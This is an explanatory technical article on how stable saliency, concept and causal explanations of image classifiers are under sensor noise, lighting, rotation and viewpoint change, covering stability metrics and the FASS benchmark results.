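# Concept-Based and Causal Explanations of Image Classifiers under Sensor Noise, Lighting and Viewpoint Change

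## What is being explained, and what counts as a nuisance

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes such as "car" or "dog". The network learns from examples, and what it learns is spread over millions of numbers that no one can interpret directly. Researchers in explainable AI therefore write programs that explain a classifier's answers. These programs might produce a heat map over the photograph, a list of visible properties that mattered, or an estimate of how the answer would change if something in the scene were different.

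Suppose a classifier receives three photographs of one parked car: one taken from the front at noon, a grainy one taken from the same spot at dusk, and one taken from behind. It labels all three "car", but the explanations differ. The heat map highlights the headlights in the noon photograph, scattered pixels on the road in the dusk photograph, and the number plate in the rear view. The rear view is easy to accept because the headlights are out of sight, so the network has to rely on something else. The dusk photograph is more suspicious because the headlights are still there. We can't tell from the heat map alone whether the grain changed how the network reached "car", or the network worked as before and the explanation program went wrong.

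### Scores, activations and gradients

The network receives a photograph as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one, and these intermediate numbers are the layer activations. The final layer produces one number per class, the class score, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

Many explanations start from the gradient of a class score, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each input number increases slightly while the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates its use with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, S(I) = w·I + b. The gradient of this score is w, and a large weight marks an important pixel. A deep network's score is far from a weighted sum over all images, but the same formula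 approximates it near any one image I₀, with w equal to the gradient at I₀. This w is specific to I₀, and the gradient at a neighbouring image need not be similar.

A saliency map in this original form shows the gradient w as an image. One backward pass through the network computes w, and each pixel's value is the largest absolute value of w across its colour channels.

Concept explanations use properties that people can name, instead of pixels. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect pictures of a concept, such as striped things, along with random pictures. They find the direction in a layer's activations that separates the two groups, then measure how the "zebra" score responds to a small step in that direction. Other methods look for recurring patterns in the activations and name them afterwards. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying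 Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) distinguish saliency maps, which show "where", from concept explanations, which show "what". For example, a saliency map that highlights a car's front end does not show whether the shape of the headlights mattered or their shine.

To measure a causal effect, one intervenes by setting a variable to a chosen value, written do(x = a), and records how the classifier's output changes on average. The variable may be a single pixel or a property of the scene. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) show why intervention matters in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. In their example, cars and bicycles appear together in the training photographs with a correlation of 0.8, but the classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Editing the cars out hardly changes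 the "bicycle" score, so the causal effect of cars is close to zero. A method that relies on correlation can still identify cars as a reason for that score.

### Four kinds of nuisance

A nuisance factor changes the image but is irrelevant to the question. Soatto and Chiuso (2014), in *Visual Representations*, rightly define nuisances relative to the task. A program that only has to name a car can ignore the angle from which the camera sees it, but a program that has to steer around the car needs that angle. For an object classifier, the usual nuisances fall into four groups by how they change the pixels.

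Sensor noise adds a random value to each pixel. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) attribute one common form to low light and another, shot noise, to the discrete nature of light.

A change in lighting rescales or shifts the pixel values. Soatto and Chiuso model it as any smooth change that preserves order, so that a pixel brighter than its neighbour stays brighter. They call this a crude approximation. Moving a lamp to the other side of the car, for example, casts new shadows and changes the order. Lighting changes and noise also tend to occur together, as in the dusk photograph.

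A shift or rotation within the image plane moves pixel values to new positions without changing them, apart from losses at the edges and some rounding.

A change of viewpoint alters the image much more. When an object rotates out of the image plane, its picture deforms in a way that depends on its three-dimensional shape, which a single image cannot supply, as Soatto and Chiuso point out. Some surfaces disappear and others come into view. Simple tests that edit existing photographs therefore cannot fully reproduce a change of viewpoint. For example, the benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich includes a "tilt" that imitates small three-dimensional rotations, but it cannot show surfaces that were hidden in the original photograph.

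Some of these changes, such as a shift, can be reversed, but additive noise and occlusion destroy information. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) adds that a reversible change may become irreversible when combined with an irreversible one. Whether a change is reversible matters for deciding what a good explanation should do. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, consider only reversible changes. For an image x and a transformation g, they call an explanation e invariant if e(gx) = e(x), and equivariant if e(gx) = g·e(x), meaning that the explanation transforms in the same way as the image. A saliency map should be equivariant, so if a car moves ten pixels to the left, the highlighting on its headlights should move with it. A list of the concepts present should be invariant,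 because moving the car doesn't change which concepts are in the image.

That reasoning does not hold for a new viewpoint. If the wheels are no longer visible, an explanation that still lists "wheel" as visible evidence is wrong, even if it looks consistent. The table extends the ideal to all four nuisances, assuming that the network reaches its answer in the same way before and after the change, as far as the visible parts allow.

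| Nuisance | Ideal saliency map | Ideal list of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | stays the same | stays the same |
| Lighting | stays the same | stays the same |
| Shift or rotation in the image plane | moves with the object | stays the same |
| New viewpoint | follows the parts still in view | drops hidden parts, may gain new ones |

### Grounds for hope and for doubt

Researchers had reasons to expect concepts to be more stable than pixels. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, observe that explanations based on single pixels are often noisy and sensitive to invisible artifacts, and propose strokes, textures or shapes as better units. Part of the appeal is statistical, since a concept such as "striped" draws on many pixels and independent random errors partly cancel in an average. If each of 10,000 pixels carries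 independent noise of a given size, the noise in their mean is a hundredth of that size. This is only a rough guide, because a network does more than average pixels. The argument also doesn't apply to lighting, because brightening every pixel by the same amount brightens the mean by that amount too.

Averaging over many photographs also makes an explanation more stable. The score that Kim and colleagues compute describes a whole class, so one grainy photograph of a zebra among hundreds barely affects it. Averaging helps little, however, if all the photographs come from the same poor camera.

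Causal effects are meant to separate one variable's contribution from the values that the others happen to have. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the output is the product of two inputs, a and b. Integrated Gradients is a saliency method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. With (2, 2) as the reference, it credits a with about 3.5 when the input is (3, 5) and about 51 when the input is (3, 100), although a equals 3 both times. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading. Their method sets a to 3 and averages the output over the values that b can take, so a has the same effect in both cases.

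The first answer may not be the misleading one. With b at 100, raising a by one adds 100 to the output, against 5 in the other case. The causal average is steadier because it no longer describes the particular input, but someone who wants to know why this photograph got this label may need the information that averaging removed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also argue that shifting the inputs by a constant does not change their attributions. Their argument compares two functions, one of which compensates for the shift, so it does not cover a single network that receives a brighter photograph.

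The main reason for doubt is that every activation in the network is computed from the pixels, so noise in the image passes into the activations on which a concept explanation is based. In the method of Kim and colleagues, the direction for "striped" stays fixed once they have found it, but they measure how the class score responds to that direction at the activations of a particular photograph. If those activations change, the gradient there can change too, just as the pixel gradient does. Fel and colleagues show that scoring a concept's importance amounts to running an attribution method, the family that includes saliency maps, on concepts instead of pixels. A weakness of the attribution method can therefore reappear in the concept scores. Causal effects are exposed to the same problem because they are averages of outputs that have passed through the same layers.

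A classifier's activations can change substantially while its predicted class stays the same. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on a toy data set and perturbed its inputs slightly. Every perturbed point kept its predicted class, but some had activations far from those of the original point and close to those of the opposite class. Because the network was small and wasn't trained on photographs, the example doesn't show how often sensor noise has the same effect on a large classifier.

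### When an explanation ought to change

The demand for stable explanations goes back to a short workshop paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), which proposes a way to score whether similar inputs lead to similar explanations, as it argues they should. It argues that an explanation meant to be valid around an image should stay roughly constant near that image, and that anyone using it to predict the classifier's output on a slightly different image needs it to hold there too.

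Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then added Gaussian noise to a handwritten digit. The classifier's confidence barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, especially those from LIME and occlusion. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the image, while occlusion covers patches of the image and records the effect on the score. They also searched for the small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would alter the saliency map most. The classifier's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307 and the two photographs look practically identical, but the maps are strikingly different. Because this change was a worst case found by search, it is weaker evidence about ordinary cameras than the noise added to the digit. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) restates the requirement in terms of small, non-adversarial noise, which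 is closer to what a sensor produces. The problem remains, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) starts from imperceptible changes that drastically alter the maps of Integrated Gradients without affecting the predictions.

The requirement implicitly assumes that the classifier itself behaves alike on both images, and Agarwal and colleagues object to it on this ground. They argue that if the classifier gives a perturbed image the same label through different activations, a faithful explanation, meaning one that accurately describes what the model computes, should differ as well. A shared label is therefore rather weak evidence that two explanations should match, and near-identical probabilities are only somewhat better.

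In some cases the premise holds by construction. Crabbé and van der Schaar consider models whose output is exactly the same for every image and its transformed version. An explanation that does not respect this symmetry misdescribes the model. In one of their examples, such a model gives a picture of a T-shirt the same probability before and after a transformation, but the saliency map produced by Gradient SHAP changes. Ordinary classifiers rarely have such a strict guarantee, least of all for noise or a new viewpoint.

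The choice of explanation method can also decide which model looks more stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared saliency maps for chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning three networks, using only images that all three had classified correctly both times. They measured overlap as the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in either. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3's maps overlapped more than DenseNet201's (0.777 against 0.699), but with Grad-CAM++ they overlapped less (0.643 against 0.690). The experiment changed the networks rather than the images, so these figures do not carry over to noise or lighting. But there too, a claim that a classifier's explanations are stable means little unless it names the explanation method.

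If a classifier is erratic, whether its explanations should be stable depends on their purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a network that gives weight both to the object and to noise in the background. Someone debugging it needs to see the noisy pixels in the explanation. Someone who wants to learn about the objects themselves may prefer to see only what the network uses consistently. For that reader, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would even ask for explanations more stable than the model, although these leave out part of what the network does.

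Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity to the input. A program that coloured the centre of every photograph red would pass any test of stability but reveal nothing about any classifier. They therefore measure faithfulness separately. They alter the image substantially, use the explanation to predict how far the classifier's score will move, and compare the prediction with the actual change. Averaging explanations over slightly altered copies of the image made them both less sensitive and more faithful in most cases, as long as the smoothing was moderate.

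## How the stability of an explanation is measured

To test whether grain changes the explanation for the parked car, a researcher can make a grainy copy of the noon photograph, check that the classifier still labels it "car", generate an explanation for each image and compute how similar the two explanations are. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) introduces FASS, a benchmark for saliency maps that follows roughly these steps. Each step involves choices that affect the final score, and some of these choices have little to do with the classifier or the explanation method.

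### Simulating the nuisance

A researcher has to choose whether to measure stability under typical changes or under the worst possible one. Hendrycks and Dietterich average a classifier's performance over common corruptions, whereas adversarial tests use the small change that does the most damage to a particular classifier. The average is more relevant for sensor noise, because a camera's noise does not depend on which classifier processes the image.

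The easiest way to imitate sensor noise is to add Gaussian noise, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and a fixed standard deviation σ. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar approximate low light with σ = 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about 38 steps on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary digital photograph, enough to produce heavy grain. They also rotate images by 15 degrees, as an unsteady hand might, shift them by 20 pixels, multiply the brightness by 1.5 and apply strong JPEG compression. Because they test only one strength of each change, their results don't establish whether explanations change gradually or fail at some threshold.

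Gaussian noise leaves out much of what happens in a real camera. A sensor counts photons, and a count of N fluctuates by roughly √N. A bright pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 1%, and a dark one that collects 100 by about 10%. Noise with a fixed σ does not vary with brightness in this way. It is also independent from one pixel to the next, while blur mixes neighbouring pixels and JPEG compression produces errors in blocks of 8 by 8. Averaging over neighbouring pixels cancels independent errors more effectively than shared ones.

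The "-C" benchmarks of Hendrycks and Dietterich cover more of this ground. ImageNet-C takes photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and applies 15 types of corruption at five severities each:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot (photon counting), impulse (isolated extreme pixels, for example from bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
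| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Fog at severity 3 is harder for a classifier than brightness at severity 3 because fog hides the object more often. To account for such differences, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors on each corruption by those of an older network, AlexNet. Averaging explanation scores over the 15 corruption types raises the same problem, but there is no agreed reference to divide by. The benchmark also stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the "Gaussian noise" images contain some compression error. A companion set, ImageNet-P, contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image slides, rotates or brightens a little at a time. Hendrycks and Dietterich use it to see when predictions change, but it would work equally well for finding the frame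 at which an explanation changes.

All of these corruptions edit a finished photograph, whereas a physical sensor model starts from the properties of the camera. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), an open-source library, can use one such model, pyBSM, to compute an image's blur and noise from properties such as the lens aperture and the size of the detector elements. A researcher could use it to test how a cheaper lens would affect an explanation.

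The toolkit's published demonstrations with saliency maps are simpler than that. NRTK's *Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation* mentions a pyBSM-based perturbation, but its code only replaces each pixel with the average of a small square around it. With squares of 3, 5 and 7 pixels, the correlation between the clean and blurred saliency maps was 0.50, 0.36 and 0.05 for a picture of a ship. For a picture of a cat, it was close to zero at all three sizes. These are only two pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, and a 7-pixel blur removes much of the detail at that size, so the numbers do little more than illustrate the procedure. Another NRTK demonstration increases blur and "salt" noise (random white pixels) in steps on satellite images, but it reports the squared difference between the maps for the true class and the predicted class, which does not measure how much noise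 has changed the explanation.

### Keeping the pairs with the same answer

The ship and cat experiment explains the true class at every level of blur, whether or not the classifier still chooses it. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar object to comparisons that ignore whether the prediction changed. They argue that if noise changes the prediction from "car" to "truck", the explanation should change too, and that counting this as instability attributes the classifier's error to the explanation method. They therefore score only prediction-preserving pairs, in which the original image and its altered version receive the same top class. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) had already studied such pairs, and Agarwal and colleagues included the same condition in their stability formulas in 2022. FASS also reports the retention ratio, which is the share of pairs that meet this condition.

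This ratio matters because the filter changes which photographs are scored. In some FASS conditions, fewer than 1% of pairs pass, and those are probably unusually easy images. The filter can also make comparisons between classifiers unfair. If one classifier's prediction stays the same on 900 of 1,000 noisy photographs and another's on only 100, their average scores are based on different sets of photographs. Scoring both classifiers only on the photographs that pass for both would be fairer.

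The filter also allows large drops in confidence. A photograph whose "car" probability falls from 0.95 to 0.40 passes as long as no other class scores higher. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar considered limiting the change in confidence, but left the limit out to avoid choosing a threshold.

Agarwal and colleagues divide the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the layer activations. If both change by 30%, the ratio is 1, and the explanation may have changed only because the activations did. If the explanation changes by 30% but the activations by only 3%, the ratio is 10, which suggests that the explanation method is unstable. They call this ratio relative representation stability, although a higher value means a less stable explanation. When the activations are not accessible, a variant uses the change in the class scores instead. The idea is sound, but the formula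 divides each entry's change by its original value, so a pixel whose original importance was almost zero can dominate the result. Agarwal and colleagues tested the measure only on tables of credit, bail and income records. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) also tries to separate changes in the explanation from changes in the network, but does so when selecting the inputs, by choosing pairs that the model treats as similar.

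### Computing both explanations

Some explanation methods give a different answer each time they run, even on an unchanged image. LIME, for example, relies on random samples, and *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows two runs on one photograph that highlight different regions. If two runs on the clean photograph share only 60% of their top pixels, a 60% overlap between the explanations for the clean and noisy photographs is not evidence that the noise changed the explanation.

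In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) isolate the variation between repeated runs of an explanation method on the same input. They run each method 50 times, which gives every feature a distribution of importance scores, and treat the ranking as reliable for as far down as these distributions stay clearly apart. The distance between two distributions p and q is 1 − ∫min(p, q) / ∫max(p, q), which is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. One of the methods, SHAP, divides credit for the prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. With a random forest as the classifier, the reliable part of SHAP's ranking was at least as long as that of LIME's for 74% to 100% of inputs, depending on the data set. The data were tables with far fewer features than a photograph has pixels, and pixels with nearly equal importance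 would be harder to separate.

Gan and colleagues combine the two sources of variation. They explain many noisy copies of one image and, for each pixel, test whether its median importance exceeds a threshold. Suppose ten noisy copies all give a pixel on the headlight a score above the threshold. If the pixel's true median were at or below the threshold, each score would have at most an even chance of exceeding it, so the probability of all ten doing so would be at most 1 in 1,024. The test works with few copies and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does assume that the classifier's output hardly changes under the chosen noise.

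### Aligning the explanations

Noise and lighting changes don't move the object in an image, so a researcher can compare the saliency maps from before and after pixel by pixel. If the object shifts or rotates, she has to align the maps first. For example, an image with five pixels in a row might have the saliency map (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). When the object moves one pixel to the right, the map correctly changes to (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). A common way to score the match is cosine similarity, which multiplies corresponding entries, adds the products and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It is 1 for maps that agree up to scale and 0 for maps that highlight entirely different pixels. The two maps in the example score 0 when compared directly, but 1 if the researcher first shifts the original map one pixel to the right.

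Crabbé and van der Schaar turn both comparisons into scores. For a set G of transformations and a similarity measure s, they define

Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s(e(gx), e(x))

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s(e(gx), g·e(x))

where each sum runs over all transformations g in G, and |G| is the number of them. The invariance score, for lists of concepts, compares the new explanation with the original. The equivariance score, for saliency maps, compares it with the transformed original. For explanations made of real numbers, s is the cosine similarity. For a list of concepts marked present or absent, it is the share of entries that agree. When G is too large to go through, Crabbé and van der Schaar average over a random sample of transformations.

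Using the wrong score can reverse the conclusion about which explanation is more stable. Let G be the five possible shifts of the five-pixel image, with pixels that leave on the right re-entering on the left. A map that follows the object perfectly has an equivariance score of 1 but an invariance score of only 0.2, because the maps before and after the shift match only when the shift is zero. A map that always highlights the middle pixel scores 0.2 on equivariance and 1 on invariance. A map that highlights all five pixels equally scores 1 on both, so a high equivariance score does not guarantee that an explanation is informative.

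FASS rotates and shifts its images but does not describe realigning the explanation maps before scoring them. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar themselves note that after these changes, pixels in the original and altered images no longer match by position. The scores for geometric changes therefore don't separate real changes in the explanation from simple movement of the map.

Realignment can blur the map slightly. Rotating an image by 15 degrees, for example, moves most pixels to positions between grid points, so the researcher has to interpolate. Parts of the image that left the frame have no counterpart and should not count in the comparison. No single shift or rotation aligns images taken from different viewpoints, and a separate 3D consistency score exists for that case.

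### Scoring the similarity

Many stability scores ask how far an explanation can move when the image moves a little. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the local Lipschitz estimate,

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A large value means that some nearby image has a disproportionately different explanation. They name no ideal value and use the estimate only to compare methods. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) treats a very small value as undesirable too, because the explanation then hardly responds to the input.

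Max-sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues, leaves out the division:

SENS(x) = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x.

Max-sensitivity can never exceed the neighbourhood's radius r times the Lipschitz value over the same neighbourhood, but the Lipschitz value can be infinite while max-sensitivity stays modest. This can happen when the explanation is a gradient, because many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. The gradient of such a unit jumps from 0 to 1 as its input crosses zero. For the inputs −0.001 and 0.001, the Lipschitz ratio is 1 divided by 0.002, or 500. The ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach zero from opposite sides, while the change in the explanation remains 1.

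Neither maximum is easy to find. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search for theirs with an optimiser that may compute up to 200 explanations per input, or 40 for slow methods. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) follows Yeh and colleagues in taking the largest change over 50 random samples. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 50 random samples are very unlikely to come near the worst case. The result is closer to the largest change among 50 noisy photographs, which is arguably more useful than the true maximum when the images come from a camera.

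Multiplying all of a method's importance scores by ten would raise its max-sensitivity tenfold without changing how the map looks. To correct for this, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* rescales every map to length one, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) divides the change by the length of the original map. The latter also reports the mean over its 50 noisy copies alongside the maximum.

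FASS instead compares one altered image with its original, using three scores that respond to different kinds of change. Structural similarity (SSIM) slides a window of 11 by 11 pixels over both maps, after rescaling each to the range from 0 to 1. In each window it computes

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean importances in the two maps, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances and σ₁₂ their covariance. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. Where both maps are blank, the formula gives exactly 1, so SSIM flatters sparse maps. Take two maps of 224 by 224 pixels, each blank except for one bright pixel, in different places well away from each other and the edges. Only 242 of the 50,176 windows contain either pixel, and the average SSIM comes out above 0.99 although the maps highlight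 nothing in common.

Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the importance scores in two maps, not their size. It ranks all pixels in each map, including the thousands that hardly matter, and computes the correlation between the ranks, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. For five pixels, swapping the two most important ones gives a correlation of 0.9. Kendall's rank correlation is similar. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) defines it as the proportion of pixel pairs that keep their order.

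Top-k overlap compares only the k most important items. In the five-pixel example, the swap reduces the top-1 overlap from 1 to 0. FASS uses the Jaccard form with k = 100, dividing the number of values in both lists by the number in either. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* divides by k instead. Two lists of 100 values that share 50 score 0.33 with the Jaccard form and 0.50 when dividing by k, so readers need to know which version a paper uses.

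Spearman correlation and top-k overlap work equally well on lists of concept importance scores, once the concepts are in the same order. SSIM does not, because neighbouring entries in such a list have no spatial relation.

### Comparing with chance

Even when the same score applies to pixels and concepts, the numbers do not mean the same thing. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, calculates that two random lists of k items, drawn from the same n items, share k²/n items on average. Putting this into the Jaccard formula gives an expected overlap of about

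(k²/n) / (2k − k²/n) = k / (2n − k).

This approximation and the figures in the next table are this reference's own calculations. In every row, the two lists share half their items on average, which gives a raw Jaccard score of about 0.33. The last column applies Kuncheva's correction, (observed − expected) / (k − expected), where "observed" and "expected" are numbers of shared items. The corrected score is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for random ones.

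| Top-k list | Expected Jaccard by chance | Corrected score when half is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 150,528 pixel values | 0.0003 | 0.50 |
| 10 of 100 concepts | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 5 of 10 concepts | 0.33 | 0.00 |

A Jaccard score of 0.33 is respectable for pixels but no better than chance for a top five drawn from ten concepts. For this reason, *Regularized Greedy Column Subset Selection* (2018), a paper on choosing columns from a data table, reports the score expected by chance next to its own.

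Other scores can also stay above zero when two explanations are unrelated. FASS rescales Spearman correlation to run from 0 to 1, so unrelated rankings receive 0.5, then averages the result with SSIM and Jaccard. The problem is worse when the score is the share of matching entries in a long list of concepts. If each explanation marks 5 of 100 concepts as present and the two sets don't overlap, 90 entries still match and the score is 0.90.

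Kuncheva's correction also assumes that every item is equally likely to appear in the list and that items enter it independently. Pixels violate both assumptions. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle of the image, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) shows how much this can affect a related test, which checks whether the brightest point of a saliency map lies inside a box around the object. A random point passes 59% of the time because the boxes cover 59% of the average image.

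The importance values of neighboring pixels also change together. Grad-CAM, a saliency method that FASS includes, enlarges a coarse map of 7 by 7 cells to the full image, so each cell covers about 1,000 pixels. Its 100 highest values usually surround a single peak, and they stay in the top 100 or drop out of it together. A floor of 0.0003 is far too low for such a map. Agarwal and colleagues and Conti and colleagues include a method that assigns importance at random. This provides a floor for any score but has the same weakness, because random values do not form smooth patches. A more demanding comparison would use the explanation of a different photograph of the same class. If the maps for the clean and grainy car are no more alike than the maps for two different cars, even a high score is not evidence that the explanation is stable under grain.

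## Gradient-based saliency maps under noise, lighting and rotation

Gradient-based saliency methods use different information from the network. The plain gradient is the slope of the class score at one image, Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path from a baseline image to the input, and Grad-CAM combines activations on a coarse grid near the network's output. Noise, brightness and rotation therefore affect these methods at different steps of their computation.

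### Steady scores with unsteady slopes

Training fits a network's scores to the training images but doesn't directly limit the slopes of those scores, and two functions with almost the same values can have very different slopes. For example, adding the ripple 0.001 sin(1000x) to a score f(x), where x is one pixel value between 0 and 1, changes the score by at most 0.001. But it changes the slope by cos(1000x), which can be as large as 1, because differentiating the sine brings out a factor of 1,000. Moving x by π/1000, or about 0.003, can take the ripple's slope from 1 to −1. One step on the 0 to 255 scale is about 0.004, so where f is fairly flat, the pixel's gradient can change sign under a change too small for an ordinary image file to store.

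The slope of a ReLU unit changes abruptly at the point where the unit switches on or off. The gradient of a ReLU network therefore jumps whenever sensor noise switches a unit, and a deep network has many units that noise can switch.

Random noise can also fail to reveal ripples in a score that depends on many pixels. Suppose the score contains one ripple for each of the 150,528 values in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Random grain raises the contributions of some ripples and lowers those of others, so the changes mostly cancel and the score shifts by only about 0.4. Someone who knows the network could instead move every value to the nearest peak of its ripple, again by less than one grey level, and add about 150 to the score. Resistance to ordinary noise is therefore weak evidence of a smooth gradient. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar note, in reviewing earlier work, that imperceptible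 adversarial changes can drastically alter a saliency map without changing the prediction.

### From slopes to maps

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline x′, often a black image, and fades it into the photograph x. The contribution of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where S is the class score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In practice a program computes the gradient at a series of points along the path, averages these gradients and multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's distance from the baseline. The contributions of all pixels add up to S(x) − S(x′).

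With a single pixel, adding up the slopes along the path removes the ripple almost completely, because the sum equals the change in output and the ripple changes the output by at most 0.001. With two pixels, a and b, this limit applies only to the total of their contributions. Let the ripple be 0.001 sin(1000(a − b)) and the baseline black. If both pixels are 0.5, the difference a − b is zero all along the path, so the slopes stay at 1 and −1 and the contributions are +0.5 and −0.5. If a rises to 0.51, the score changes by only about 0.0005, but the slopes now alternate in sign along the path and largely cancel, leaving contributions of −0.028 and +0.027.

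Lighting affects each pixel's contribution through the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). For a score that is a weighted sum of two pixels with weights 1 and 3, a black baseline and pixel values of 0.8 and 0.2 give contributions of 0.8 and 0.6. Brightening both pixels by 0.2 changes the contributions to 1.0 and 1.2, so the second pixel now ranks first, although the gradient is still (1, 3). With a grey baseline, a contribution changes sign when its pixel goes from darker to lighter than the grey. FASS uses a baseline of zeros but first subtracts ImageNet's average colour from each image, so its baseline is probably mid-grey rather than black.

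GradientSHAP draws a baseline at random from a set, picks a random point between it and the photograph, and multiplies the gradient there by the difference between photograph and baseline. It averages the result over many draws. Because the draws are random, the saliency map varies somewhat even when the photograph is unchanged. FASS uses only a baseline of zeros, which makes GradientSHAP close to Integrated Gradients with randomly placed points. The two methods should therefore score similarly in FASS, and the comparison does not show how GradientSHAP behaves with varied baselines.

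Grad-CAM works further from the pixels. The last convolutional layer of a typical network divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and computes many such grids, called channels, each responding to a different pattern. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell and averages it over each channel:

αₖ = (1/49) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j),

where Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k in cell (i, j). It then weights each channel by its αₖ, adds the channels together, sets negative cells to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.

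In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the class score is a weighted sum of the channel averages in this last layer, so the slope for each cell is the same for every photograph. Noise cannot change Grad-CAM's weights in such a network and can affect the map only through the activations, so the ripple problem disappears at this step. In networks that transform the activations further before the class score, the weights can still vary with the image.

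### The FASS results

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME on about 70,000 images from ImageNet, MS COCO (everyday scenes) and CIFAR-10. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels across. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Combining the four methods, three datasets and four networks with five changes to each image gives 240 conditions.

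On ImageNet, Grad-CAM had a composite score of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for Integrated Gradients, 0.43 for GradientSHAP and 0.33 for LIME. Grad-CAM also scored highest on the other two datasets. Across all three datasets, the three gradient methods averaged 0.50 under geometric changes and 0.56 under photometric changes (brightness and noise).

The methods differ more on the score's components than on the composite. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients has a structural similarity of 0.71 but a top-100 overlap of 0.06, meaning that roughly 11 of its 100 highest values stay in the top 100 after a change to the image. Grad-CAM keeps about 48. The published composites are plain averages of the three components, which fits the stated formula only if the Spearman rank correlations are already rescaled so that unrelated maps receive 0.5. On that reading, Integrated Gradients' 0.60 corresponds to an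 actual correlation of about 0.21, and LIME's 0.58 to about 0.16. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar would then be too generous in taking LIME's figure as a sign that its ranking is comparatively well preserved.

LIME scores about 100 patches of similarly coloured pixels, and the patch boundaries shift when the image changes. Its structural similarity on ImageNet is 0.34, at most half that of the gradient methods.

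### How much of the ranking survives a check

FASS does not realign the maps, so it counts highlights that correctly move with the image as unstable, and this penalises fine maps more than coarse ones. Rotating a photograph by 15 degrees moves the midpoint of each edge by 29 pixels, and points nearer the centre by less. A Grad-CAM cell is 32 pixels wide, so most of this movement is smaller than one cell, as is a 20-pixel shift. On the fine map of Integrated Gradients, the same movement puts almost every highlight on a different pixel. Part of Grad-CAM's lead under rotation therefore comes from how FASS compares the maps.

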